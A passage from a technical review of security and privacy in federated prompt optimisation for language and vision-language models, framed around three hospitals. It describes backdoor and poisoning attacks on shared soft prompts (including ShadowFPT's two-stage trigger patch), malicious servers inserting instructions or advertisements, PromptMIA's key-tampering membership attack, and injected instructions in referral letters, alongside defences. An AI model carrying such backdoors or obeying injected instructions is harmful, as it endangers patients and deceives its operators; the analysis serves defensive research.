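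The filter also relies on clients to report honestly. The published procedure does not check that the embeddings come from the images used to train the soft prompt, so Hospital C could train on triggered photographs and send embeddings of clean ones. SABRE-FL always removes m clients, so with m = 1 it would miss the attack and also drop Hospital A or B. Khan and colleagues' attackers alter their training data but report its embeddings honestly, and the good results in the table depend on that.

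A filter can use information that reveals much less about the clients' data than embeddings do. In *INDEXGUARD*, a method for federated fine-tuning of language models, clients report only which parts of their update changed most. A false report would still be a problem unless the server could check it against the update.

### Attackers who share a trigger

The colluding clients in *BadPromptFL* average their triggers after each round, so they all train their soft prompts on the same faint noise. The server is honest and by default merges the uploads without inspecting them.

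With classes divided unevenly between clients, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and CLIP version. The lowest rate was 32%, on photographs of pets. Accuracy on clean images usually changed little: on a dataset of human actions, it fell from 79.3% to 77.6% while the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time. The success rate rose with the share of malicious clients and in most cases approached 100% once that share exceeded 20%.

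Defences gave mixed results. A variant of Krum left the attack's success rate above 80% in all ten cases tested. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, which seems well suited to colluding attackers. With one version of CLIP, it cut the success rate to 1.7% on human actions but only to 77.8% on everyday objects. It also lowered ordinary accuracy on satellite images from 76.3% to 32.1%, below the 37.5% that CLIP scored with no learned prompt.

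*BadPromptFL* also tested STRIP, an inference-time check that blends other images into an input and measures how much the prediction varies. A strong trigger should keep the prediction the same, but the scores for triggered and clean images overlapped too much to separate them. Embeddings looked more promising, because most triggered images lay apart from clean ones in a two-dimensional plot. This fits the idea behind SABRE-FL, although *BadPromptFL* did not test that filter.

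### When most of the attack never reaches the server

The attack in *ShadowFPT* needs only one malicious client among 20. It puts most of the effort into the trigger, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the corner of the image. The attack has two stages:

1. Before the collaboration starts, the attacker optimises the patch on its own copy of CLIP. It pushes the embedding of a patched image towards the target label, and also makes the activity in CLIP's intermediate layers resemble that of real images from the target class.
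2. In each round, the attacker adjusts the patch to the current global prompt. It then trains its soft prompt on clean and patched images and uploads only the prompt.

On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the model classified patched images from other classes as the target class 90.36% of the time, averaged over nine merging rules. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison reached 19.81%. Accuracy on clean images was 87.7%, about one percentage point lower than under that earlier attack.

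Robust merging made almost no difference. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of soft prompt. The middle column shows the strongest earlier attack under each rule:

| Merging rule | Strongest earlier attack | ShadowFPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 60.9 | 98.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 32.6 | 98.0 |
| Krum | 22.7 | 96.6 |
| FLTrust | 33.3 | 98.3 |
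| FLAME | 13.2 | 97.9 |

FLAME, which held Khan and colleagues' attack to 16.4% on Aircraft, barely affected ShadowFPT. The two results are not directly comparable, because a patch gives the attacker more freedom than invisible noise and the datasets differ. The middle column is a fairer comparison, since those attacks faced the same 20 clients. Each client held five classes that no other client had, so honest prompts must have differed considerably. FLAME still contained the earlier attacks in these conditions, so the variety among honest clients does not by itself explain ShadowFPT's success.

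A test in which the attacker skipped the second stage offers a better explanation. The first-stage patch still succeeded on 49.75% of Caltech101 images with an unpoisoned soft prompt, so more than half of the full effect needed no malicious upload. The true proportion may be higher, because the second stage both poisons the prompt and keeps improving the patch, and the improved patch stays on the attacker's machine. The paper does not separate the two changes, so it is unclear how much the poisoned prompt adds.

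The evidence that the malicious upload resembles honest ones is weaker. It is mainly a plot that reduces every client's prompt to two dimensions, where the attacker's prompt nearly coincides with the honest average. Prompts that look alike in such a plot can still differ in other dimensions. The failure of so many different merging rules is stronger evidence, although they could also have failed because the patch hardly depended on the prompt. *ShadowFPT* gives no error bars or repeated runs, but gaps of 37 to 85 points between the two columns are too large to attribute to ordinary variation.

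The paper did not test SABRE-FL, which it cites as another method that depends on visible anomalies. SABRE-FL looks for anomalies in the embeddings of clients' images, and ShadowFPT's patch works by shifting those embeddings, so the filter might catch an attacker that honestly sent embeddings of its patched images. It might also miss them, because its classifier learned from faint noise, while the patch imitates real images of the target class. An attacker that sent only clean embeddings would evade the filter.

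An attacker can also keep a malicious update close to honest ones without using an artificial patch as the trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) studied ordinary federated learning, in which clients train the model's weights, and used natural features of the image as triggers. The attacker also penalised its own update for differing from the honest ones. The attack kept high success rates against trimmed mean, FLAME and a variant of Krum on images of faces and traffic signs.

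A server can filter only on what it observes, so inspecting uploads more closely will not fully reveal an attack whose trigger stays with the attacker until someone uses the model. The trigger must eventually appear in an input. The hospital that receives the photograph can therefore try to detect it, which the server could not, but STRIP's failure shows that this is also difficult.

### What carries over to text prompts

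The limit on what a server can observe also applies to text. An instruction hidden in a referral letter can mislead a model even if every client is honest, which makes it the closest equivalent of a patch that works without a poisoned prompt. A malicious client could make such a letter more effective. Suppose Hospital C's prompt advises giving priority to the referring doctor's remarks. This would look like sensible clinical advice at the server and would cause harm only when someone forged a letter. A model trained to distrust instructions in data would help more against this attack than a stricter server filter, though the global prompt would be telling the model to trust the letter.

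In both settings, honest clients with unusual data make filtering harder, and malicious clients can falsify the evidence they report. For example, if the server asked each hospital for its accuracy on private records, a malicious hospital could make up a number.

By contrast, an attacker needs gradients and intermediate-layer activations to build a patch like ShadowFPT's, and the clients that Liao and colleagues studied cannot obtain these. Such a client could develop a trigger on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the commercial one, but the success rates measured on CLIP give little indication of how often it would. If the hospitals chose an open-weight model to keep their records away from a provider, Hospital C would have the same access as the attackers in these experiments.

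SABRE-FL's method does not transfer easily either. It detects altered training inputs, but a client using CPInj writes a harmful prompt directly and does not need to alter any patient's notes, so embeddings of its records would look normal. The reassuring result from *FedPrompt* is also specific to vectors, because a summary does not shrink one client's instruction to a tenth of its strength.

Text gives the defender one advantage over soft prompts, which can carry a backdoor in numbers that nobody can interpret. A text prompt that responds to a code phrase normally has to mention or describe the phrase, and a careful reader may ask why it is there. An attacker would do better with a natural trigger, such as a type of patient. Hospital C's dose rule already uses one, since it harms patients with severe kidney disease without naming them.

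## What an untrusted server can do, and how to limit it

Filters, robust merging rules and APAgg all run on the server, so they protect the hospitals only if its operator is honest. A malicious operator can switch them off, while an honest-but-curious one runs them as agreed but also searches the uploads for private information.

### What an uploaded prompt can reveal

The most direct leak is a copied example, such as a worked case based on Hospital A's kidney patient. *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), an early work on private prompt learning, describes text prompts as instructions that contain examples from the task data. *DP-OPT* (2023) found that prompts written by Deep Language Network, an automatic optimiser, leaked private data directly.

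Local rules reveal facts about a hospital rather than a patient. The server learns from Hospital C's unit conversion that the hospital's laboratories use two systems, and a new group of rules about one drug might reveal that a hospital has started a trial. Rules about rare cases can also reveal facts about a patient. If a hospital treats only one person with a certain inherited disease, a knowledgeable reader may learn something about that person's treatment from a new rule about the disease, even though the prompt contains no name or number.

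The server can narrow down the source of a rule by comparing each local prompt with the global prompt it sent out. With four local steps on batches of three records, at most 12 records shaped the difference.

It is unclear how often collaborative prompt optimisation leaks in these ways. Chen and colleagues warn of the danger but do not measure it. In *DP-ES*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test with 200 invented personal profiles and searched the resulting prompts for exact copies of personal data. They found 40 in prompts from an optimiser they had set up to leak, and none in prompts from their own private method. The 40 copies are therefore not an estimate of ordinary leakage, and the search would have missed any paraphrased data.

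### Limiting the influence of one record

Hospital A could delete names and numbers before uploading, but this would not hide a rule that came from a single patient. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one record can change the output. Let M be the optimiser, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible prompts, the method must satisfy

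P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Suppose ε is 0.71 and δ is 0.00001. If the optimiser would mention kidney disease 10% of the time without a certain patient's record, it can do so at most about 20% of the time with it. There is also a limit on how well anyone can guess from the prompt whether the optimiser used the record. Starting from even odds and ignoring the tiny δ,

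highest possible success rate = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 67% for ε = 0.71.

Numerical methods protect privacy by adding noise to gradients, but adding noise directly to a text prompt would make it incoherent. *DP-OPT* instead randomises the choice of words. It shows private examples to an ensemble of language-model runs, counts the next tokens they propose, and draws one at random, favouring those with high counts. A detail from one patient's notes rarely gets enough support to appear in the prompt.

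The newer DP-ES works with whole prompts and uses private data only to score them. It runs for three rounds:

1. A language model writes variations on the current best prompts until there are six candidates. It sees no private records and no criticism based on them.
2. The optimiser tests each candidate on 10 of the 200 private examples and adds random noise to its score.
3. It uses the noisy scores to choose two candidates as the starting point for the next round.

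At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest noisy score from any round. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for Alpaca, where a language model rated the answers:

| Method | GSM8K (mathematics) | MedQA (medical questions) | BANKING77 (customer requests) | Alpaca (general instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad, no privacy | 95.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| DP-OPT | 49.5 | 93.5 | 75.3 | 87.1 |
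| DP-ES | 88.1 | 99.7 | 73.5 | 86.8 |

DP-OPT was unstable on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points across 30 runs, compared with 3.2 for DP-ES. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to DP-OPT building prompts word by word, which leaves it unable to undo an early choice that noise has distorted. They tested their own adaptation of DP-OPT for models they could reach only through an API, so the original might behave differently.

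The good results for DP-ES are weaker evidence of private learning than they appear. One record can change the average score on 10 examples by 0.1, and the method adds noise with a standard deviation 10 times as large, 1.0, to a score that lies between 0 and 1. A candidate that is 50 points more accurate than another gets the higher noisy score only about 64% of the time, and one that is 10 points more accurate only about 53% of the time. Most of the 88.1% probably comes from the language model's ability to write a sensible mathematics prompt without private data.

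This matters for the hospitals because the model that writes the candidates is never shown what went wrong with a patient. It might propose a kidney check unaided, but it couldn't determine which units Hospital C's laboratories use. More data would at least make the scoring useful. With 20,000 records and batches of 1,000, the same noise setting would give a standard deviation of 0.01 and the same ε, but it would require 18,000 scored answers instead of 180.

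More data would not remove the conflict over rare cases. If only one patient's record shows that a rule is needed, a differentially private optimiser must produce almost the same prompts without that record, so it can hardly learn the rule. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. If a hospital started a new DP-ES run in each of three collaborative rounds, the total ε could reach 2.13, and the highest possible success rate for guessing would rise from 67% to 89%. Facts that hundreds of records support, such as Hospital C's two systems of units, may remain visible throughout.

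### When the server writes the prompt

A malicious operator can add a harmful instruction to the global prompt after the merge, so the instruction does not have to get past a filter or survive a summary. If the operator waits until the last round, the instruction also does not have to withstand edits by honest clients. The operator then has to meet only one of the three conditions that a malicious client must meet, which is that the instruction causes harm.

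The operator can also send different prompts to different hospitals. Hospital B might receive the harmful version while Hospital A, whose kidney patients would reveal the harm, receives a clean one. The hospitals can detect this with little effort by comparing the prompts they received over a channel that the server does not control. Comparison does not help if they all received the same harmful prompt, so they then have to rely on their own acceptance tests and on the model's resistance to it.

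A server might instead tamper with the prompt so that clients' next uploads reveal more, for example by asking for rules illustrated with real cases. Nguyen and colleagues' PromptMIA, an attack on soft prompts, uses tampering to find out whether a client holds a particular record.

### How PromptMIA finds a record

PromptMIA targets systems where clients share a pool of soft prompts, 20 in the main experiments. Each soft prompt has a key, a vector that indicates which images it suits. For every image, a client computes a vector with a public model, picks the four soft prompts whose keys are most similar to it, and trains only those.

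Suppose the server has a photograph of a skin lesion and wants to know whether Hospital A trained on it. The attack takes one round:

1. The server computes the photograph's vector with the same public model.
2. It replaces four of the keys with new ones that are closer to this vector than any of the other 16. It makes the four slightly different from each other so that they do not look like copies.
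3. It sends the altered pool to Hospital A and waits for the update.
4. If all four of the altered entries have changed, it concludes that the hospital has the photograph.

The attack never misses a photograph that the client processes, because that photograph always selects all four altered keys. It gives a false alarm when other images select the same four. Nguyen and colleagues measured success by averaging the attack's accuracy on images the client had and on images it did not have, so guessing would score 50%. Across four image benchmarks and three models, success generally stayed above 90%. It was still close to 80% on the hardest benchmark with 1,024 images in a batch, where there are more chances for a false alarm.

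Since the attack never misses a patient, a success rate of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the server asked about 1,000 people of whom 10 were patients, it would flag all 10 and about 99 others. PromptMIA is therefore more dangerous when the server uses it to check someone it already suspects of being a patient than when it uses it to search a whole population.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that differentially private training does not stop the attack, because the attack depends only on whether a soft prompt changed, and noise on the updates hides only how it changed. They did not test this. Their argument holds if the client adds noise only to the soft prompts it selected. If it added suitable noise to all 20, every entry would change, and a guarantee covering the whole upload would limit the server's success to the e^ε / (1 + e^ε) given earlier.

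They did test noise on the images themselves. With batches of one or four images, the attack still succeeded about 95% of the time at ε = 3, the strongest setting, which is roughly what the formula allows. The same noise reduced accuracy on one benchmark, CIFAR-100, from 78% to 50%. Searching for the altered keys with outlier detectors worked no better. One found all of them, but only 27% of the keys it flagged were altered, and another found none.

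PromptMIA also worked in a test that used only text, so it is not specific to images. But it requires a pool from which clients select prompts, whereas FedTextGrad gives every client the same prompt. The nearest equivalent might be for the server to add a false rule about a rare disease to that shared prompt. Only a hospital with such a patient would have reason to correct the rule, so a correction would suggest that the hospital has one. This signal would be much less reliable than PromptMIA's, because small batches often miss the relevant patient and the rewriting model may not trace the error to the rule.

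### A merged model that advertises

Zhu and colleagues studied a dishonest aggregator that infers information about clients' data and tampers with a question-answering model's weights rather than a text prompt. The server uses the clients' gradients to identify words that probably occurred in their data, then has a language model turn this unordered list into plausible questions and answers. It adds an advertisement to some of the answers and trains the merged model on the mixture just before releasing it. An earlier attack would be weaker, because later updates from honest clients would probably reduce its effect.

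With four clients and full training of Llama-3.1-8B, 95% to 100% of answers to trigger questions contained the advertisement, while ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. On two datasets, reconstructing data from 5% of the gradients was enough for similar success.

Measures that protect confidentiality did little to prevent the tampering. When Zhu and colleagues added as much noise to the clients' updates as stable training allowed, the attack still succeeded every time. Even when no attack took place, the noise lowered the average quality score for medical answers from 7.69 to 3.69 out of 10. When the server could see only the sum of the clients' updates, the attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

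Defences on the client side worked better. The server's final training changed the weights 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as a normal round. A client could notice this, although an attacker could limit the change. Further training on a client's own data reduced the attack's success from 95% to 80% after 20 steps and to 8% after 100 steps of five examples each.

With a text prompt, an operator could insert an advertisement by adding one sentence. Zhu and colleagues mention prompt manipulation as one of the simpler routes open to a malicious server. The hospitals would have a better chance of noticing, since they can read the prompt. But a summary may reword everything, so they could not assume that an unfamiliar sentence came from the operator.

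### Adding up uploads without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets a server compute a total without learning what each client contributed. Suppose the three hospitals hold the values 4, 7 and 5. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One member of the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All results wrap round at 100, as hours do on a clock. If the masks are 30 for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 51 for B and C, the hospitals upload:

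- Hospital A: 4 + 30 + 12 = 46
- Hospital B: 7 − 30 + 51 = 28
- Hospital C: 5 − 12 − 51 = −58, which wraps round to 42

The uploads add up to 116, which wraps round to 16, the correct total. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. A single upload reveals nothing, because the random masks make every number from 0 to 99 equally likely.

If Hospital C goes offline before uploading, its masks do not cancel and the total is useless. Earlier protocols handled such dropouts by having devices stay online for several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a newer Google protocol in which each device submits its data in one message. Small committees of devices then help unlock the total, with noise added for differential privacy.

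The method works for any merge that only adds or averages. It could average soft prompts, or add up FedPOB's matrices and vectors, without exposing any one client's contribution. It does not suit every soft-prompt system. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one system, designed for clients with different data, first matches up similar soft prompts, which is not a simple sum.

A language model needs the words themselves to summarise prompts. The hospitals could turn each word into a number and mask it, but the server would recover only the sum of the three hospitals' numbers at each position. For example, the sum of the numbers for "kidney", "weight" and "units" would correspond to an unrelated word or to none. Concatenation also fails, because its output is the uploads themselves.

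The hospitals could exchange scores instead of merging text. A language model would write candidate prompts without seeing any uploads, each hospital would test the candidates on its own records, and secure aggregation would add up the scores. This would extend the scoring step of DP-ES to several parties. It would also share that method's main weakness, because no hospital could contribute advice that was missing from the model's candidates.

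### Hidden uploads cannot be filtered

If Hospital C uploads a masked 60 instead of a masked 5, the server gets a total of 71. It cannot detect that anything is wrong or identify which hospital caused the increase. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) explains that secure aggregation preserves sums and averages but makes medians, trimmed means and checks of individual clients impractical.

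More elaborate cryptography can reduce the conflict, but it requires more computation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists schemes that combine hidden updates with Krum-style rules. These rules compare and sort values, and the computation must follow the same steps whatever the values are, because otherwise the steps would reveal them. Under this restriction, even a simple comparison takes a lot of computation.

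The conflict is sharper with text, because an LLM judge has to read Hospital C's prompt to look for an attack, and APAgg has to read all three prompts to collect evidence of what changed. Hospitals that hide their prompts from a curious operator therefore lose the operator's help against a malicious client.

### Judging only the merged result

The server can still examine the merged result. Assumpcao and Villas propose a scheme called FPP, in which a group of clients tests each new numerical model on private data and reports the loss, a measure of error. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server goes back to the approved one.

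The server also gives each client a reputation score, which starts at 1. It multiplies every participant's score by 0.85 after a rejected round and by 1.2 after an approved round, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with low scores are less likely to be selected. Honest clients who happened to share a round with an attacker should recover in later rounds.

In a test with 12 clients and artificial data, FPP reached about 80% accuracy without an attack and close to 80% when one client sent random noise, which ruined ordinary averaging. The test was small and the attack crude, and a more careful attacker could exploit weaknesses in the scheme. A rejected round multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 and an approved round multiplies it by 1.2, so a client that attacks every second round keeps its reputation (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). A client can also report a huge false loss, which raises the average enough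 to reject a good model. Because FPP selects the clients with the highest losses for training, the false loss also helps the attacker get selected. The server sees the individual losses even when the updates are hidden, so it could use their median instead of their average.

If three hospitals all took part in every round, reputations would be useless because all three would always receive the same penalty. Going back to an earlier version would still help.

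In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) have the server monitor each client's reported loss instead. If the loss jumps or stops changing, the server gives that client's update less weight for several rounds. With five clients and one attacker, accuracy on handwritten digits was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. But the attack consisted of reporting false losses. Plain averaging does not use reported losses, and the paper does not explain why false ones would lower its accuracy. An attacker could also send a harmful update with a believable loss. The paper leaves combining the method with secure aggregation to future work.

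These schemes can protect the hospitals' uploads from a curious server only if the uploads can be merged without exposing them to it. Merging text this way requires running a language model on prompts that the operator cannot read.

### Running the merge in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. Its memory is encrypted, so the machine's operator should not be able to read the data or change the program while it runs. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A client that knows the agreed program's fingerprint can check that the two match before sending anything.

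Google uses such environments to learn what people record with its Recorder app without letting staff read the transcripts. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how the system works:

1. A phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in a trusted execution environment. It checks that the service's software appears in a public log, where outsiders can inspect it.
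2. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to protected environments that run those programs.
4. A language model inside the environment reads one transcript and assigns it a topic, such as a business meeting. The system then clears the model's working state before the next transcript.
5. Another program counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise for differential privacy and releases the totals.

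*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system runs Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on transcripts from users who have agreed to help improve the app. Google's developers can change the question they ask the model as often as they like. Even if they wrote a question that only one person's transcript could match, the result would be a count of zero or one with noise added, which would not reliably reveal whether that transcript matched.

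Lagzdin and Ramage say that the guarantee applies to each user with ε = 1, while Cheu and colleagues say that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two are equivalent only if each user contributes one upload. A user who contributes several has weaker protection.

The hardware can still leak information about what it is processing through the length of encrypted data, a program's running time and its pattern of memory use. Cheu and colleagues do not claim to prevent such leaks, and they assume that the hardware's manufacturer does not collude with the operator. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new leaks, so their protocol combines protected hardware with secure aggregation, which keeps individual values encrypted even if the hardware's protection fails. Secure aggregation works for sums, but a language model that merges prompts would still need them unencrypted.

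### If the output were a merged prompt

A trusted execution environment could resolve much of the conflict between hiding prompts from the operator and inspecting them. The hospitals would encrypt their prompts for an environment that runs an agreed filter and merge, so the filter could read every prompt without exposing any to the operator. The environment could then sign the global prompt and encrypt it for the hospitals, which would prevent the operator from reading it or replacing it unnoticed. The operator could still block uploads or shut the system down.

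Google's privacy guarantee would not apply to merged prompts, because it depends on the noisy totals. One transcript can change a count by only a limited amount, but a summary can repeat a patient's details from one hospital's prompt in full. The merging model also has to read all three prompts together, so the system couldn't process each upload separately. Hospital A would still need to remove private details or use a differentially private optimiser before uploading.

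The wording of the request to the model would also matter much more. Google can leave this request out of the access policy because the noise protects users however the request is worded. With a merged prompt, an operator who could change the request might tell the model to quote Hospital A in full or add an advertisement. The policy would therefore have to fix the request, the model and the filter's settings, and the hospitals would have to check all three.

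Fake clients would also become more dangerous. Google's system allows for an operator submitting invented data, and uses noise to protect the real users. Without noise, an operator who could read the global prompt might use fake clients to isolate Hospital A's advice. The environment should therefore accept only uploads signed by known hospitals.

Computing power should be less of an obstacle, because the hospitals need only one merge per round, whereas Google designed its system for billions of uploads a day. A 4-billion-parameter model might not summarise medical advice well, but Cheu and colleagues were already preparing to use protected graphics processors for models with more than 20 billion parameters. If the hospitals wanted a commercial model to do the merging, they would depend on a provider's private inference service.

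### Proving that the merge followed the rules

Verifiable aggregation uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a server did what it promised. Lesaignoux and colleagues apply it to a numerical merge that excludes outliers:

1. Each client sends its update to the server and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because nobody else can read the contents and the client cannot change them later.
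2. The server adds up the updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the total. It excludes those below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest.
3. The server publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed these steps for the committed updates without revealing the updates or which ones it excluded.

The method uses a similarity threshold because medians and Krum involve sorting and other steps that take a lot of computation to prove. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average across the attacks tested. The server could produce a proof, and others could check it, within minutes.

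Such a proof would expose Zhu and colleagues' cheating aggregator, because the model the aggregator released would not match the proven average. It would also expose a server that left out Hospital A, because the proof covers every valid upload. The proof does not keep updates confidential from the server, which receives them all unencrypted. It also assumes that at most half of the clients are malicious, because the server compares each update with a total that malicious clients help to determine.

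If the global prompt is a concatenation of the hospitals' texts, the hospitals can check it without cryptography. Each hospital checks that its own text appears unaltered, and they confirm with each other that they received the same version. Any text that no hospital recognises as its own must have come from the server.

A summary is much harder to verify, because the proof would have to cover every calculation inside a language model. The hospitals could instead repeat the merge with the same open-weight model and compare the results. But each hospital would need to see all the uploads, and small differences between computers can change a model's wording. Attestation from a trusted execution environment would avoid both problems.

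Any of these methods could confirm that the agreed model produced the summary from the prompts the hospitals uploaded, but not that the hospitals had written those prompts honestly. If Hospital C had uploaded its rule to approve any drug whose dose is in the normal range, a server that followed every step correctly could still send that rule to the other two hospitals with a valid proof.

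## Relying on the LLM provider

Protected hardware and cryptography can keep Hospital A's prompts from the server's operator, but they hide nothing from the LLM provider. Each patient's notes go to the provider at least twice per local step, so with the standard CPInj settings Hospital A makes at least 24 calls containing notes per round, or 72 over three rounds, plus the calls that carry correct answers and criticism. The server receives three prompts over those three rounds.

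A hospital that tests each global prompt on an LLM provider's model before adopting it exposes more patients' notes to that provider. Detecting a five-point drop in accuracy takes about 365 questions, and the provider sees the notes behind all of them.

How much extra data optimisation exposes to the provider depends on how the hospital already uses the model. If its clinicians already send every patient's notes to the same provider, optimisation reveals little more than the correct answers and the criticism. If the hospital runs a model on its own machines for patient care and rents a stronger one only for optimisation, it exposes records that no outside company would otherwise see.

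### What providers keep

The three largest US developers publish terms for business customers who call their models through an API. These were the main terms in 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (paid Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission | No, unless the customer agrees to share data |
| Usual retention of prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
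| Zero data retention | With approval | On request, but not normally for Fable or Mythos models | With approval, for each project |

OpenAI keeps the data to detect abuse, and can keep it longer if the law or the safety of its services requires. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives the same purpose and lets authorised employees read flagged prompts. Anthropic's pages differ slightly. *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says conversations are not retained by default, except with Anthropic's most capable models. Both allow Anthropic to keep flagged content for up to two years. A hospital should plan for the longer periods unless its contract is stricter.

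Even 30 days is probably long enough to cover a whole three-round collaboration. If all three hospitals use one provider, its logs could briefly hold the pooled dataset that the hospitals meant to avoid creating.

Zero data retention means that the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has returned the answer, but it does not cover some features. A hospital might run hundreds of test questions as a batch, for example, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's batch service qualifies for zero retention. OpenAI stores batch data until the customer deletes it, and Anthropic keeps it for 29 days. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, Google stores the prompt for 30 days when a call uses Google Search, and customers cannot turn this off.

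According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, ordinary Gemini calls in projects created since 26 October 2026 also go into a log by default, which is for the customer's own use and which the customer can turn off. Google also offers discounts of up to 50% to customers who let it use their data to improve its products, and tells them not to submit sensitive information if they accept. A hospital that chose the discount would give up the main protection in the table.

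Renting a model through a cloud company can add another party. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says data retained through Google Cloud stays there, but Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring terms require customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing of that data with Anthropic. The hospitals should settle in writing which company can read their records.

Developers want these logs because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for such patterns without ending zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined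 safety signal. Customers must supply storage that they control.

All of these terms are promises about what the provider does with text its computers can read. A hospital can enforce them through its contract, but it can't tell from the answers it receives whether the provider deleted anything.

### What a dishonest provider could change

A provider could also break its duty of integrity in any of its three roles. When it answers questions, it has a financial motive to substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer chose. This could harm the hospitals even if nobody intended it, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Chen and colleagues optimised prompts on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and moved them to a 3-billion-parameter version. On the smaller model, the optimised prompts raised accuracy from the original prompt's 0.51 to 0.66 on multistep arithmetic,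 but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.72 on GSM8K. If a provider switched models after optimisation, the hospitals might therefore do better with their original prompt.

A cheaper model would also write worse criticism, since Chen and colleagues consider small models too weak to optimise prompts well. A malicious provider could write criticism that steers every rewrite towards a harmful rule, much as false scores did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

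A hospital can limit this by scoring answers with its own code, but only if the provider does not know the correct answers, which TextGrad's second call reveals. A dishonest provider could recognise a question it had seen before and return the right answer whatever the prompt said, making a harmful prompt look excellent. The hospital should therefore test prompts on separate questions whose answers it never sends to the provider.

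A provider in the merging role could add an instruction to the global prompt or leave out Hospital A's kidney check. This would look the same to the hospitals as tampering by the server, and an honest server operator might not notice it.

### Detecting a substituted model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat substitution as a statistical question. The customer collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and then calculates

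difference = average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The result is close to zero if the same model wrote both sets. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model to save memory. When Gao and colleagues tested commercial services for four Llama models in summer 2024, 11 of 31 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. A difference does not prove deceit, because a provider may have compressed the model for speed or configured it differently.

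*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are much weaker against subtle or adaptive substitution, such as using a cheaper model for only some calls. Suppose that the real model answers yes to a borderline question 70% of the time and the cheaper one 50% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a complete switch requires about 90 answers each from the API and the real model. If the provider switches only a tenth of calls, the API's rate falls from 70% to 68%, and the test requires about 8,400 answers from each. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is a stronger test, but many APIs do not reveal them.

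The hospitals also need a trusted copy for comparison, which they can obtain for an open-weight model but not for a closed one. With a closed model, they could ask the same questions in every round and look for a sudden change in the answers. This would detect a switch during the collaboration, but not one made before it began. It would also miss a provider that recognised the questions and used the right model only for those.

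### Using several providers

Using a different company for each role limits what any one of them can do, although it also increases the number of companies that the hospitals depend on. If each of three providers had an independent 2% chance of tampering, the chance that at least one did so would be about 6%. The effects on each role also differ:

| Role given to a separate provider | Main gain | Main cost |
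|---|---|---|
| Answering | A dishonest critic can no longer fake the test results | Two companies see material derived from patients' notes |
| Criticism | The hospital can use a stronger critic with a cheaper answering model | The critic sees answers that may quote the notes |
| Merging | No company that sees patient records writes the global prompt | Another company sees all the local prompts |

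Giving two providers the same task protects better against tampering than dividing tasks between them, because the results can be compared. Merging is the easiest task to duplicate, since it takes one call per round and involves no patient records. The server could ask two companies to merge the same three prompts and flag any instruction that appears in only one result. The results will differ even without tampering, so someone would have to check each flagged instruction against the uploaded prompts. Duplicating the answering task would reveal every patient's notes to a second company.

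### Running the model locally

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends no records to a provider and knows which model it is using. It still has to trust its own staff and computers, and the developer that trained the model. It can check that nobody altered the downloaded file, but this does not rule out a flaw or backdoor that was already in the model when the developer released it.

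The main drawback of using a local model has been lower quality, because the models a hospital can easily run are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. One compromise is to optimise the prompt on a commercial model using invented patient records, then use that prompt with the local model on real records. Chen and colleagues' transfer results suggest that this could work for some tasks and fail for others, so the hospital would have to test the final prompt on its own model. Invented records would also lack facts that only real ones contain, such as Hospital C's use of two systems of units in its laboratory results.

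### Removing private details before the call

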